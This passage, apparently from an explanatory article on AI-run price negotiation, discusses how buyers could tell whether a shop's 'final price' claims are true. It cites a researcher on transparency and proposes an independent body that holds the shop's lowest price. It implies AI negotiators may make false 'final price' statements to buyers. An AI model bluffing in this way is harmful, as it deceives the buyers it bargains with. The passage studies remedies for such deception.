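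The shop has the most complete record but also the most to gain from leaving things out. Buyers could pool what they have seen, but they would rarely know whether a price they accepted was really final. An online marketplace could automatically record every offer, including those in failed negotiations, but if it takes a commission, it earns more when buyers accept. In Stanford HAI's article, Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote *The Automated but Risky Game*, says it would help if firms were more transparent about their use of AI, and that this might require government policy.

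One remedy would be for the shop to deposit its lowest price with an independent body before each negotiation. That body could check all 100 "final price" statements in the example, including the 80 that buyers accepted, and later publish how many were true without revealing any single limit. The shop would have to be barred from selling below the deposited price, because otherwise it could deposit 480 and still sell for less.
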